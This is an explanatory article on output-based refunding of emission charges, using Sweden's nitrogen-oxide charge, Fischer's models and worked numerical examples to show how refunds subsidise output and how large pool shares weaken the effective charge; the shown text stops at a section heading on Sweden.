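# Output-based refunding of emission charges, and how it works when few firms share the pool

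## How an emission charge refunded by output works

Under an output-refunded emission charge, firms pay a fixed amount for every unit of pollution they emit, and the government returns the money to the same firms in proportion to each firm's output. Economists call this return output-based refunding, and the money returned is the refund pool. The standard real example is Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides, gases from burning fuel that contribute to acid rain, which dates from 1992.

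### Why polluters pay

A power station's owners pay for fuel and workers but not for the damage its exhaust gases do when they acidify lakes, so they have little reason to consider that damage when they decide how to run the boilers. Carolyn Fischer's *Rebating Environmental Policy Revenues* (2001) starts from the standard remedy, which goes back to Arthur Pigou, of setting the emission charge, t, equal to the marginal damage, D. Marginal damage is the harm to society from one more unit of emissions. The charge makes that harm a cost to the owners.

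A firm's emissions equal its output q times its emission intensity μ, the pollution per unit of output (for instance, kilograms of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour), so it can reduce them in two ways. It can lower μ through abatement, which requires costly measures such as better burners or equipment that cleans the exhaust gas, or it can reduce its output q.

Suppose the charge is 4 per kilogram and a firm emits 6 kilograms for each unit it makes. Cutting that to 5 kilograms saves the firm 4 per unit, so it will make the cut if the equipment costs less than that. It keeps abating until the next kilogram would cost more than 4 to remove. Every other firm facing the same charge stops at the same point, so no firm spends 10 to remove a kilogram that another could have removed for 3. Economists like charges for this reason. The charge on the firm's remaining emissions also raises the cost of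 each unit it sells, so its price goes up, customers buy somewhat less, and emissions fall further.

### Why governments give the money back

Under an ordinary tax, the firm pays for abatement and also pays tax on its remaining emissions. If the firm in the example makes 100 units and finds no abatement worth doing, it owes 2,400 a year. Thomas Sterner and Lena Höglund Isaksson, in a 2006 article on the Swedish charge, trace much of the resistance to environmental taxes to this double cost. Governments often respond by setting the tax too low to have much effect. Hagem, Hoel and Sterner (2020), in *Refunding Emission Payments*, observe that environmental taxes tend to be lower than the harm they are meant to correct, partly because governments fear closures and job losses and partly because powerful lobbies may exaggerate those risks. Refunding removes the second cost for the industry as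 a whole. The firms still pay for abatement, but the charge only moves money among them.

How much this matters politically is hard to establish, though there is some evidence from the firms that pay the charge. In 2023 Sweden's environmental protection agency, Naturvårdsverket, proposed turning the nitrogen-oxide charge into an ordinary tax. The trade bodies for the forest and energy industries, Skogsindustrierna and Energiföretagen Sverige (2023), objected in a letter to the climate minister, arguing among other things that the refund had helped make such a high charge possible. Because they had an obvious interest in keeping the refund, their letter is poor evidence that the tax was a bad idea, but it is rather good evidence that firms tolerate a refunded charge more readily than the same charge without a refund. It doesn't establish whether Sweden could have introduced its charge without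 one. Hagem and colleagues point to a strong industrial lobby against a plain tax, but they rely on earlier work by Sterner, one of their co-authors, and there is no way to test what would have happened without the refund.

Governments also worry that production will move to rivals who don't pay the charge. In the example, the charge adds 24 to the cost of each unit, so a competitor abroad, or a domestic one too small for the scheme to cover, can undercut the firm. Some of the output then moves to the competitor and the pollution moves with it, which economists call leakage. A refund of 24 per unit would remove the firm's disadvantage. Fischer (2003), in *Market Power and Output-Based Refunding of Environmental Policy Revenues*, accepts this argument but adds that a full refund is suitable only when regulated and unregulated firms make very similar products, and that a refund generally makes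 sense only if the government cannot tax the unregulated rivals' output instead.

Sweden applied its charge only to large combustion plants because equipment for measuring emissions is expensive. It refunded the revenue to reduce these plants' disadvantage relative to smaller Swedish plants, which were exempt.

A government could also return the money by sending cheques to households or by paying each firm a lump sum that doesn't depend on what the firm does. Norway's NOx Fund pays towards firms' abatement costs. Hagem and colleagues note that lump sums are attractive in theory because they don't change firms' incentives, but that without a clear principle for dividing the money, they can lead to problems with transparency and corruption. Refunding by output provides a simple rule, as long as the firms' products are similar enough to measure in one unit and the regulator can measure both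 output and emissions. All refunds to polluters have the drawback that the treasury loses revenue it could have used elsewhere.

### The net payment

The arithmetic is short. Firm i has output qᵢ and emission intensity μᵢ, so it emits μᵢqᵢ and pays t·μᵢ·qᵢ. Adding up these payments over all firms gives the refund pool:

pool = t × (μ₁q₁ + μ₂q₂ + … + μₙqₙ)

The firm's pool share, hᵢ, is its output divided by the output of all firms in the scheme, or qᵢ/Q. It receives that fraction of the pool. Now the sum in brackets is total emissions, and total emissions divided by total output Q is the average emission intensity of the whole scheme, μ̄. The firm's refund is therefore t·μ̄·qᵢ, which works out at tμ̄ for each unit it makes, the same rate for every firm. Subtracting the refund from the payment gives

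net payment of firm i = t·μᵢ·qᵢ − t·μ̄·qᵢ = t(μᵢ − μ̄)qᵢ

If the whole pool is refunded, with nothing kept for administration, the firms' net payments add up to zero. A firm that emits more than average per unit of output is a net payer, a cleaner firm is a net recipient, and a firm at the average breaks even however much it produces.

Take three firms that each produce 100 units, with intensities of 4, 6 and 8, and a charge of 4.

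| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Emission intensity | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 (average) |
| Emissions | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,800 |
| Charge paid | 1,600 | 2,400 | 3,200 | 7,200 |
| Refund at 24 per unit | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 7,200 |
| Net position | +800 | 0 | −800 | 0 |

The last row shows each firm's gain, so its signs are the reverse of those in the formula. Firm C would pay 1,600 more than firm A under an ordinary tax, and it still ends up 1,600 behind with the refund. But the refund returns the 7,200 that the industry would otherwise lose, and the cleanest firm gets back more than it pays.

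If the charge doubles to 8 and the intensities stay the same, firm A's gain also doubles, to 1,600. Frederiksson and Sterner (2005), in *The political economy of refunded emissions payment*, argue that relatively clean firms may for this reason lobby for a higher charge, since their net receipts can exceed what they spend on abatement. An industry that would have united against a tax may therefore split over a refunded charge. The incentive is limited because a higher charge also pushes the dirty firms to clean up, which lowers the average, and A's receipts depend on how far below the average it stays.

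The average in the formula weights each firm by its output, so a firm's net gain or loss depends on other firms' output and emissions as well as its own. If firm A grows to 200 units while the other two stay as they were, total emissions rise to 2,200 and total output to 400, so μ̄ falls from 6 to 5.5 and the refund from 24 to 22 per unit. Firm A now gains 1,200. Firm B becomes a net payer and loses 200, although it has changed nothing, and C's loss grows to 1,000.

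### The Swedish charge

The OECD's *The Swedish Tax on Nitrogen Oxide Emissions* reports that Sweden introduced its charge as a supplement to existing regulation, to speed up investment in cleaner combustion and abatement equipment. Units that produce at least 25 gigawatt-hours of useful energy a year pay 50 kronor (SEK) per kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emit. Sweden returns the revenue to them, less administration costs, in proportion to the useful energy they produce. Naturvårdsverket's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025) reports that in 2024, 288 plants incurred charges totalling about SEK 573 million and received a refund of SEK 8.61 per megawatt-hour.

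The formula fits these accounts closely. Average intensity in 2024 was 0.176 kilograms per megawatt-hour, which at SEK 50 per kilogram implies a refund of SEK 8.80. The agency's costs of about SEK 11 million explain most of the difference from the actual refund. Only 113 production units were net recipients, while 302 were net payers, probably because the average is weighted by output, so large, clean units pull it below the intensity of most smaller ones. The scheme also moves money between industries. In 2024, pulp and paper mills paid a net amount of about SEK 43 million, and heat and power plants received a net amount of about SEK 35 million.

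Emission intensity in the scheme has fallen by about 57% since 1992, though it has hardly improved since the mid-2010s. The charge did not cause all of that fall, because each plant also has a permit that limits its emissions. Nitrogen oxides from industrial combustion have halved since 1990, while those from industrial processes, which the charge leaves out, have fallen by only about 18%. Naturvårdsverket attributes the difference to the lack of this incentive for process emissions. The comparison is some evidence that the charge worked, but the charge also leaves out some industrial combustion, and process emissions may be harder to cut.

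### Performance standards and permits with the same structure

Two other policies produce the same net payment. Under a tradable performance standard, the regulator sets the average intensity that the industry must meet. Firms below the standard earn credits, and firms above it have to buy them. If the standard is 6 and a credit sells for 4, firm A in the example has 200 credits to spare and firm C needs 200, so C pays A 800, as before. The United States phased lead out of petrol this way in the 1980s. Refineries that used less lead than the standard sold credits to those that used more, while the government tightened the standard from 1.10 grams per leaded gallon in 1982 to 0.10 in 1986. The other policy is a cap on total emissions, with free permits that the government hands out by output. With a cap of 1,800, each of the three firms receives 600 permits, A again has 200 left over, and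 C again buys them. Fischer's 2001 paper treats all three policies as one scheme, a price on emissions combined with a subsidy on output. The charge fixes the price of emissions, the performance standard fixes average intensity, and the cap fixes total emissions. If demand for the product rises, emissions can therefore rise under the first two, whereas under the cap the permit price rises instead. These policies are spreading, and Hagem and colleagues list California, Canada and New Zealand among the places whose carbon pricing now gives industrial polluters rebates by output.

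### From accounting to behaviour

So far, outputs and intensities have been treated as fixed, and the formula has only determined who owes what. But firms choose both, and the refund affects their choice. Each extra unit of output brings in a refund of tμ̄, which is 24 in the three-firm example, so the scheme pays firms to produce while charging them for polluting. This raises the question of how the payment affects output, prices and total pollution. The question arises even with thousands of firms, each too small to notice its own effect on the average intensity.

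A large firm can noticeably affect its own refund, because its emissions are part of μ̄ and its payments are part of the pool from which it draws. In Sweden this hardly matters for a typical payer. The Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's *Impact assessment of amendments to Regulations NFS 2016:13 on measuring equipment* (2025) counts 205 operators liable for the charge in 2023, so the average pool share was about 0.5 per cent. Sterner and Höglund Isaksson say that a refunded charge gives essentially the same incentive to abate as a tax "as long as there are many producers". If three firms of equal size share the pool, each gets back a third of any extra charge it pays.

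## Why the refund acts as a subsidy to output

Suppose first that an industry has thousands of small firms, so that no single firm can change the average intensity μ̄. Each firm then takes the refund of tμ̄ per unit as fixed, as it does the market price. The refund still changes how much the industry produces. Fischer (2001) derived this result in a model of one competitive industry.

### How clean to be and how much to make

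Let c(μ) be the cost of making one unit at emission intensity μ. Cleaner production costs more, so c rises as μ falls. The cost of lowering μ a little further, written −c′(μ), grows as the firm gets cleaner. If the product sells at price P, a firm facing a plain charge earns on each unit

P − c(μ) − tμ

and a firm facing a refunded charge earns

P − c(μ) − tμ + tμ̄

The refund does not change the firm's choice of μ. As under any emission charge, the firm abates until removing another unit of pollution would cost t, or −c′(μ) = t. The refund term tμ̄ does not depend on the firm's own μ, so it does not affect this condition.

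The choice of output is different, because every extra unit brings in another tμ̄. In a competitive industry with constant unit costs, firms expand until the price only just covers the cost of a unit. Under the plain charge that means P = c(μ) + tμ. Under the refunded charge it means P = c(μ) + t(μ − μ̄), and if all firms are alike, each firm's μ equals the average and the price is simply

P = c(μ)

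Buyers therefore pay for the cleaner equipment but not for the pollution that remains. The full cost of a unit to society is c(μ) + Dμ, and a plain charge set at t = D makes the price equal to that cost. With the refund, the price is Dμ lower, so people buy some units that are worth less to them than they cost society. Each unit is as clean as it should be, but firms produce too many, so total emissions exceed the efficient level.

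When firms differ in emission intensity, a firm's net charge on one more unit of output is t(μᵢ − μ̄), where t is the charge per unit of emissions, μᵢ is the firm's emissions per unit of output, and μ̄ is the industry average. A firm dirtier than average therefore pays to expand and a cleaner one receives a subsidy, while the industry as a whole faces no net charge for producing more.

### A worked example

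Suppose demand is P = 100 − Q, the unit cost is 20 + (10 − μ)²/2, where μ is emissions per unit of output, and each unit of emissions does damage of 4. Without a policy, firms don't abate, so μ = 10 and the price is 20. With a charge of 4, firms abate until 10 − μ = 4, which lowers μ to 6 and raises the unit cost to 28.

| | No policy | Plain charge of 4 | Refunded charge of 4 | Refunded charge of 5.54 |
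|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emission intensity | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4.46 |
| Unit cost | 20 | 28 | 28 | 35.4 |
| Price | 20 | 52 | 28 | 35.4 |
| Output | 80 | 48 | 72 | 64.6 |
| Emissions | 800 | 288 | 432 | 288 |
| Welfare | 0 | 1,152 | 864 | 937 |

Welfare here is the value of the goods to buyers, minus the cost of making them and the damage from emissions. The charge drops out because someone else receives whatever the firms pay. Without a policy, welfare is exactly zero because the damage of 3,200 happens to equal the goods' value to buyers minus their production cost.

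The plain charge cuts emissions by 512. Of that, 320 comes from making the original 80 units more cleanly, and 192 comes from making 32 fewer units. The refunded charge also cuts emissions by 320 through cleaner production, but by only 48 through lower output, because output falls by 8 units.

The welfare loss comes from the 24 extra units between 48 and 72. Each costs society 52, counting 24 of pollution damage. The first of them is worth almost 52 to its buyer and the last is worth only 28, so the average shortfall is 12 and the loss is 24 × 12 = 288. (That this matches the emissions under the plain charge is another coincidence.)

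A regulator who cares about total emissions could raise the refunded charge until they fell to 288, as they do under the plain charge. That takes a charge of about 5.5 (last column). Firms then abate well past the point where another unit of abatement costs 4, because abatement has to make up for the reduction in output that the refund prevents. Compared with the plain charge, buyers get extra goods they value at about 727, but the industry's production costs rise by about 942, so society is worse off by 215. Excluding the damage from emissions, cutting them from 800 to 288 costs 896 with the plain charge and about 1,111 with the refunded one, or 24% more. The same happens under a cap of 288 if the government allocates permits by output, with the permit price settling at about 5.5 instead of 4.

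If the government has to refund the whole charge, then, marginal damage is no longer the right level for it. Fischer shows that the best intensity under full refunding satisfies

−c′(μ) = D(1 + ε)

where ε is the percentage by which output rises when emission intensity rises by 1%. The charge has an extra job here. It cannot make buyers pay for the remaining pollution, but by forcing up abatement costs it can at least raise the price somewhat and trim output. In the example ε is about 0.38 and the best refunded charge is 5.53, almost the same as the charge that brings emissions down to 288, though nothing in the theory requires the two to be so close. The formula also belongs to a model of a single industry. In a model of the whole economy that she built with two co-authors, the best refunded charge could be higher or lower than marginal damage.

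The comparison so far has been with a plain charge set at the right level, and the political case for refunding is that governments rarely manage to set one. In the example, a plain charge of about 1.76 produces the same welfare as a refunded charge of 4. The refunded charge is therefore the better policy if and only if lobbying would hold the plain charge below 1.76, which is less than half of marginal damage. Fischer similarly thinks refunding can clearly beat having no policy, or rules that prescribe what each plant must do, but she leaves open whether it beats other ways of winning the industry's consent.

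### Why the loss depends on demand

The refund does harm only by persuading people to buy more, so the size of the harm depends on how strongly they respond to the price. Let b be the number of extra units they buy when the price falls by 1. The refund lowers the price by tμ, which adds b·tμ units, and with straight-line demand the average shortfall on those units is half of tμ. Hence, when the charge equals marginal damage,

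welfare loss = ½ · b · (tμ)²

In the example, b is 1 and tμ is 24, so the loss is 288. If buyers were half as responsive around the efficient point, output would rise from 48 to 60 instead of 72, and the loss would be 144. If they were twice as responsive, the loss would be 576. Doubling the value of the pollution in each unit quadruples the loss, because that value is squared.

If demand is fixed, b is zero and so is the loss. People buy 48 units whether the price is 52 or 28, so the refund can't cause overproduction. Buyers still save 24 on each unit, and the government gives up 1,152 of revenue. Fischer compares the refund in this case to a lump-sum payment. In her model, competition passes the whole refund on to customers. The firms make no profit with or without it, but they keep their sales volume.

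The subsidy can also distort permit trading between industries whose customers respond differently to price. Fischer takes two industries under a single cap, each receiving the permits it would need at the efficient outcome and dividing them among its firms by output. Buyers in the first industry purchase a fixed quantity, while those in the second respond to the price. The subsidy expands the second industry, whose extra emissions would break the cap, so the permit price rises above marginal damage. Firms in the first industry then abate more than is efficient and sell their spare permits to the second. The industries would have had no reason to trade under a plain emission charge, and Fischer calls the gains false, although the trade resembles the ordinary kind, in which abatement moves to wherever it is cheapest.

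She also expects the losses to grow over time. A household can't do much in response to next month's electricity price, but over ten years it can insulate the house or replace the heating, so demand responds more in the long run. The refund also weakens the incentive to develop energy-saving products, because it keeps the price down.

### Reasons to support output anyway

The analysis so far assumes that pollution is the only market failure. A subsidy could help if something else already holds output below the efficient level, such as market power, existing taxes on labour, or incomplete coverage, where some competitors escape the charge. Fischer accepts that each of these can justify some support for output. But the refund equals tμ̄, the value of the pollution in an average unit, and she sees no reason why that should be the right amount.

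Incomplete coverage shows the problem clearly. Suppose the government can't tax the uncovered rivals, and each extra unit that covered firms sell displaces some fraction of a unit that the rivals would have sold. The benefit of the extra unit is the damage from the rival output that it displaces, so the right subsidy is

D × (uncovered units displaced per extra covered unit) × (emission intensity of the uncovered firms)

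If the products are identical, each extra unit displaces one rival unit. With rivals at an intensity of 6, the right subsidy is 4 × 1 × 6 = 24, which equals the refund in the example. If the products are only loosely similar and each extra unit displaces a quarter of a rival unit, the right subsidy is 4 × 0.25 × 6 = 6. A refund of 24 is then 18 too high, while no subsidy is only 6 too low. With straight-line demand, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the full refund causes nine times the loss of no subsidy. This is why Fischer warned in a 2003 paper that the wrong subsidy can be worse than none.

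The refund also depends on which firms the regulator puts in the same pool, so firms have preferences about the pool that are unrelated to how much output support they need. A producer of a dirty product would like the regulator to define the product narrowly, because the pool's average emissions per unit of output, and therefore the refund, would be higher. A cleaner producer would rather share a pool with dirty ones.

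Existing labour taxes provide another argument for the refund. An income tax reduces what people can buy with an hour's wages, so they work less. An emission charge worsens this distortion by raising prices, which reduces the buying power of wages further. A refund limits the price rise and so avoids some of the added distortion. Fischer accepts this, but says the gain may not outweigh the extra cost of abatement. She adds that a government could instead keep the revenue and use it to cut the labour tax itself, without making polluting goods artificially cheap. In simulations of carbon permits that she ran with co-authors, allocating permits by output was always less efficient than a plain tax or an auction.

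More recent work suggests that existing taxes matter more than her reply implies, at least while a policy is mild. In *China's Nationwide CO2 Emissions Trading System*, Goulder, Long and colleagues (2025) simulated China's carbon market with a model of 31 industries and the tax system. The market is a tradable performance standard in which the government sets an emission intensity, called a benchmark, for each type of plant. They compared the standard with a cap-and-trade system that reached the same emissions but gave firms free permits regardless of their output. In 2020–2023, when the market covered only electricity, the standard cost 0.3% more than cap and trade. When they cut all existing taxes in the model by a fifth, the gap grew to 10.5%. The industries in China's market are taxed more heavily than the rest of the economy, so they were already producing too little, and the output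 subsidy partly offset this.

But the effect fades. Over 2020–2035 as a whole, the standard costs 5.8% more than cap and trade, and lower taxes would hardly change that figure. Fischer's point about revenue also holds in the same model. Gradually replacing free permits with auctioned ones cuts the cost of the policy by 29–43%, and the saving is especially large when the government uses the auction revenue to reduce taxes on capital and labour.

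### How large the effect is in practice

In Sweden the subsidy is small. Fischer's 2003 paper puts it at 10% or less of the variable cost of generating power, based on a refund of about SEK 10 per megawatt-hour and variable costs of SEK 100–200 in combined heat and power plants. The refund has since fallen slightly. Fischer considers the Swedish charge a reasonable use of refunding because demand for electricity doesn't respond much to price and the exempt small plants sell the same product. Her reservation is that the scheme excludes wind and hydropower. A charge without a refund would have made them more competitive with plants that burn fuel, and the refund largely removes that advantage.

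Canada applies what amounts to a tradable performance standard to greenhouse gases from heavy industry. The government's December 2025 discussion paper, *Driving effective carbon markets in Canada*, gives competitiveness and leakage as the reasons for this design. It also notes that demand for credits has to exceed the expected supply, a condition that a fixed charge doesn't need. Otherwise the credit price falls below the official carbon price, which weakens the incentive to abate.

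Estimates from Alberta's oil sands suggest how little carbon pricing adds to the cost of an extra unit of output under such a system. Fellows (2026), in *Buckets of Oil and Barrels of Steam*, used production and emissions data for individual projects and found that carbon pricing changed the marginal cost of a barrel in 2023 by between −$1.09 and +$4.05, depending on the facility's emission intensity. This change corresponds to t(μᵢ − μ̄) in the derivation, with the official standard in place of the average. At the negative end, a company earns more in credits for an extra barrel than it owes for the emissions. According to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Average Oil Sands Facility to See Less Than $2 per Barrel* (2026), which summarises the study, no facility analysed is projected to pay as much as $5 a barrel at any point up to 2050. The Canadian Climate Institute puts the average carbon cost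 at 9 cents a barrel today and under 50 cents in 2030, if the minimum credit price rises to $130 a tonne by then.

These estimates measure cost, and the effect on output is harder to estimate. *Charting the Course* (2026), from the Canadian environmental think tank IISD, uses modelling to compare a high industrial carbon price with a flat one. In 2040, Canada's emissions are 20% lower under the high price, and its GDP is only 0.49% lower. We would expect this from a policy that works mainly by reducing emissions per unit of output. But the modelling can't show how much production the rebate preserves, because it compares two prices rather than a refunded price with an unrefunded one, and GDP is a poor measure of output in the industries that pay.

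The China study comes closer because it models the same emission cuts with and without the output subsidy. Over 2020–2035, the output of the covered industries, relative to the rest of the economy, falls by 1.34% with the subsidy (under an intensity standard) and by 3.00% without it (under cap and trade). The subsidy prevents a little over half of the fall, compared with about half in the worked example, where emissions are 288 either way. For electricity companies in 2021, free permits worth 257 billion yuan more than covered a rise of about 243 billion yuan in production costs. The subsidy also slows the growth of substitutes, consistent with Fischer's argument about the long run. Wind and solar generation rises by 4% under the intensity standard, compared with 14% under cap and trade.

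These results come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions about how easily firms and customers can switch. The simulated policy is also fairly mild, cutting cumulative emissions by 8.6%, compared with 64% in the worked example. That is probably a large part of why the extra cost is only 5.8% in the simulation but 24% in the example. The gap also widens within the simulation as the policy tightens, because the subsidy per unit is the permit price times the benchmark, and the price rises proportionally faster than the benchmark falls. Goulder and colleagues conclude that the efficiency case for moving to cap and trade gets stronger the more weight one gives to the later years.

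China intends to make that move. ICAP, an international forum on emissions trading, reports that guidelines issued in August 2025 call for absolute caps, with a mix of free and auctioned permits by 2030. But a cap will not necessarily end the output subsidy, because part of it remains as long as producing more brings a firm more free permits. *Modelling and Calibration of Climate-Related Credit Risk Under the Emissions Trading System* (2026) describes how the European Union, which caps total emissions, still bases free permits on product benchmarks and each firm's level of activity.

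## How a firm's share of the pool weakens the charge

When only a few firms share the pool, a firm that pollutes more raises the average intensity μ̄ noticeably, which increases its own refund. In her 2003 paper, Fischer compared a refund from a shared pool, as in Sweden, with a fixed refund rate per unit of output, which no firm's own emissions can change. Under a fixed rate, a firm pays the full charge on each extra unit it emits, but with a shared pool it gets some of that money back.

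### What it costs to pollute more

In the earlier example, three firms each make 100 units of output, with intensities of 4, 6 and 8 and a charge of 4. If firm A lets its intensity rise from 4 to 5, it emits 100 more units of pollution and pays 400 more. That 400 goes into the pool, and since A makes a third of the output, it gets 133 back. The extra pollution therefore costs A 267, or 2.67 per unit emitted, although the official charge is 4.

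The general result comes from the net payment. Firm i pays the charge on its own emissions and receives the fraction hᵢ of the pool:

net payment = t·μᵢ·qᵢ − hᵢ × t(μ₁q₁ + μ₂q₂ + … + μₙqₙ)

Now raise μᵢ slightly and keep every firm's output the same. The first term grows at the rate t·qᵢ. The firm's own emissions are also one of the terms in the brackets, so the pool grows at the same rate, and the firm receives hᵢ of the increase. Its net payment therefore rises at the rate

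t·qᵢ − hᵢ·t·qᵢ = t(1 − hᵢ)qᵢ

Dividing by output leaves the effective charge, t(1 − hᵢ), which is what a firm loses by emitting one more unit, net of the change in its refund. The firm abates until −c′(μ) = t(1 − hᵢ), whereas a small firm would abate until −c′(μ) = t.

In the example, the 267 that A loses goes to B and C, whose refunds each rise by 133. The charge costs a firm only the money that goes to its rivals. A monopolist has no rivals in the pool, so it gets back everything it pays and has no reason to abate.

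The table gives the effective charge for different numbers of equal firms. The last column uses the earlier worked example, in which a unit costs 20 + (10 − μ)²/2 to make, the charge is 4 and intensity without a policy is 10.

| Firms in the pool | Pool share of each | Effective charge | Emission intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very many | close to 0 | 100% of t | 6 |
| 50 | 2% | 98% of t | 6.08 |
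| 5 | 20% | 80% of t | 6.8 |
| 3 | 33% | 67% of t | 7.33 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% of t | 8 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 10 |

Sterner and Höglund-Isaksson's condition that there be many producers is not very demanding. With ten equal firms, each keeps 90% of the incentive to cut emissions, and with twenty, each keeps 95%. The problem is serious only when there are fewer than ten firms or one is much larger than the rest.

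The charge weakens even if firms don't collude or misreport anything, because each firm counts the refund when it decides whether a cleaner burner is worth the money. A manager who looked only at the emissions bill and treated the refund as a windfall would abate as if the charge were t. So t(1 − h) describes only firms that take the refund into account. Firms with a large share of the pool are the most likely to do so, since they have the most money at stake.

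### What it costs to produce more

For a small firm, the net charge on an extra unit of output is t(μᵢ − μ̄). A large firm's extra unit also changes the average emission intensity, and therefore the refund on all the units the firm already makes.

One more unit with intensity μᵢ moves the average by about (μᵢ − μ̄)/Q. The refund per unit changes by t times that amount. Since the firm makes qᵢ units, and qᵢ/Q is its pool share, its total refund changes by hᵢ·t(μᵢ − μ̄). The net charge on an extra unit of output is then

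t(μᵢ − μ̄) − hᵢ·t(μᵢ − μ̄) = t(μᵢ − μ̄)(1 − hᵢ)

Firm A pays a charge of 16 on an extra unit and receives a refund of 24, a gain of 8. But A is cleaner than average, so the extra unit lowers the average and reduces the total refund on A's existing 100 units by about 2.67, leaving a net gain of 5.33. Firm C, which is dirtier than average, pays 32 on an extra unit and gets back 24, a loss of 8. The extra unit raises the average, and the larger refund on C's existing units reduces the loss to 5.33. Firm B is at the average and neither gains nor loses.

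A large pool share reduces both the reward a clean firm gets for expanding and the penalty a dirty firm pays. Small firms face nearly the full reward or penalty, so two equally clean firms can have different incentives to grow. Fischer lists the resulting shift of production among participants as a separate effect in the 2011 version of her paper.

If all the firms are alike, every μᵢ equals μ̄ and the net charge on output is zero, whatever the number of firms. Two such firms sharing a pool therefore have less incentive to abate, because they face only half the charge on pollution, but the refund still keeps production high by cancelling the whole charge on an extra unit of output. The refund per unit rises as the number of firms falls, because the firms abate less and so pay in more for each unit they make. In the example behind the table, it is 24 with very many firms and 32 with two.

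### Firms of different sizes

Suppose five firms with the same abatement technology have 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5% of the pool, and the charge is 10. Suppose also that these shares stay fixed while the firms decide how much to abate. Lowering intensity by x costs x²/2 per unit of output, so the marginal cost of abatement is x, and each firm abates until x equals its own effective charge.

| Pool share | Effective charge, and so abatement | Abatement cost per unit of output | Net charge on an extra unit of output | Total cost the policy adds to an extra unit |
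|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | 18.00 | +7.50 | 25.50 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 28.13 | −1.88 | 26.25 |
| 20% | 8 | 32.00 | −6.00 | 26.00 |
| 10% | 9 | 40.50 | −15.75 | 24.75 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 45.13 | −21.38 | 23.75 |

The average effective charge, weighted by output, is 7.25. There is a shortcut to this number. Each firm contributes its share times its effective charge, or hᵢ × t(1 − hᵢ), and since the shares add up to one, the total is

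average effective charge = t(1 − H), where H = h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²

Here H is 0.16 + 0.0625 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.275, which gives 10 × 0.725 = 7.25. H is the Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration. For n equal firms it is 1/n, so these five firms weaken the charge as much, on average, as about 3.6 equal firms would. Because the shares are squared, H depends mostly on the largest firms. The largest firm accounts for 0.16 of the 0.275, while merging the two smallest would raise H by only 0.01.

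The firms also stop abating at different marginal costs, whereas under a plain charge they would all stop at the same one. With these pool shares, the smallest firm spends 9.5 on its last unit of abatement and the largest spends 6. Moving one unit of abatement from the smallest firm to the largest would save about 3.5 and leave total emissions unchanged. Neither firm has a reason to do this, and no single charge would equalize their marginal costs, because t(1 − h) differs between firms of different sizes at any t.

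The five firms spend an average of 26.94 per unit of output on abatement. The same average reduction would have cost 26.28 if each firm had abated by 7.25, so the uneven effort raises the cost by only about 2.5%. Fischer proves more generally that, for two firms with different production costs, reaching a given average intensity always costs more in abatement with a shared pool than with a fixed refund rate.

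The weaker average incentive causes more of the loss here than the uneven abatement does. Suppose the charge of 10 equals the marginal damage. Then abating by 10 everywhere would produce benefits of 100 per unit of output at a cost of 50, for a net gain of 50. Abating by 7.25 everywhere would produce a net gain of 46.22, and the actual uneven abatement produces 45.56. Of the 4.44 lost, 3.78 comes from abating too little on average and 0.66 from spreading the abatement unevenly.

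The proportions can reverse when one firm has 30% of the pool and many tiny firms share the rest. H is then 0.09 and the average effective charge is still 9.1. The total loss is only 1.35, and about 70% of it comes from the gap between the large firm's charge of 7 and the small firms' charge of 10. The average t(1 − H) is therefore a good guide to the loss when several firms are large, but it may not reveal that a single firm faces a much weaker charge than the others.

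These figures depend on the cost function. With costs of x²/2, abatement is proportional to the effective charge, so a 27.5% weaker charge means 27.5% less abatement. If the cost of further abatement rose more steeply, for instance because every firm had already fitted the obvious equipment, the same weakening would reduce abatement by less.

The largest firm has the weakest reason to abate, so it ends up the dirtiest, although it has the same technology as the others. A firm may have grown large because it has cheap fuel or good managers, so the refund can make it more polluting even if its emissions are no harder to cut. The largest firm is also the only one of the five that pays more than it gets back on each extra unit it makes. It pays a net 7.50, while the smallest firm gains 21.38. This is less unfair to the largest firm than it looks, because it spends only 18 per unit on abatement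 and the smallest spends 45.13. When abatement spending and the net charge are added together (the last two columns of the table), the policy raises the cost of an extra unit by between 23.75 and 26.25 for every firm.

Under a fixed refund rate that returned the same revenue, all five firms would abate by 10 and spend 50 per unit on abatement. Their charges and refunds would cancel out, so the policy would raise the cost of an extra unit by 50. The shared pool raises that cost by only about half as much, so we would expect these firms to produce more than under the fixed rate and to pollute more per unit. Fischer finds the same in a model of two firms under Cournot competition, where each firm takes its rival's output as given when choosing its own. For the same charge, the shared pool leads to lower marginal costs for both firms, higher output and higher total emissions. She also finds that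 when the two firms' production costs differ, output and emissions remain higher than under the fixed rate even if the regulator raises the charge until average intensity is the same.

The lower marginal cost mostly reflects abatement that the firms haven't done, so it isn't an advantage here. Assuming fixed shares probably causes little error in this example, because the added costs differ between the five firms by at most 2.50. With other abatement costs the differences could be larger, and the policy would then also change how output is divided among the firms.

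### Pool share and market share

The h in these formulas is a firm's share of the pool, not a measure of its market power. That share can be very different from the firm's share of the market in which it sells. Fischer distinguishes a "rebate market" from the product market. For example, prices may be set on an international market while only the local industry pays the charge.

Two steelworks of equal size that each sell 1% of the world's steel can't influence its price. But if they are the only steelworks in a country that charges its steel industry for emissions and refunds the money by output, each has half the pool, and the effective charge is half the official one. By contrast, a company that supplies all the district heating in a town may have considerable market power, because its customers can't easily switch. It still faces almost the full charge if it shares a pool with several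 hundred other plants across the country.

The regulator therefore has some control over pool shares, because it decides who belongs to the scheme and whether to run one pool or several. It needs to measure those shares by owner. A company with five plants receives five refunds, and pollution at any plant raises all of them, so the relevant h is the company's combined output from all its plants. If two firms merge, each immediately faces a weaker charge, even if their plants stay the same.

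Fischer (2002) points out in *Output-Based Allocation of Environmental Policy Revenues and Imperfect Competition* that firms in the scheme are likely to have large shares of the pool where market power or incomplete coverage is the reason for subsidising output. The refund therefore often weakens the charge most where the case for subsidising output is strongest.

When firms have large shares, the refunded charge is also no longer equivalent to a tradable performance standard. Under a standard, the regulator fixes the average intensity in advance, so a firm can't raise its allowance by polluting more, however large it is. Fischer adds the condition that firms take the price of credits as given, which is doubtful when only two or three of them are trading.

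### Why Sweden mostly escapes the problem

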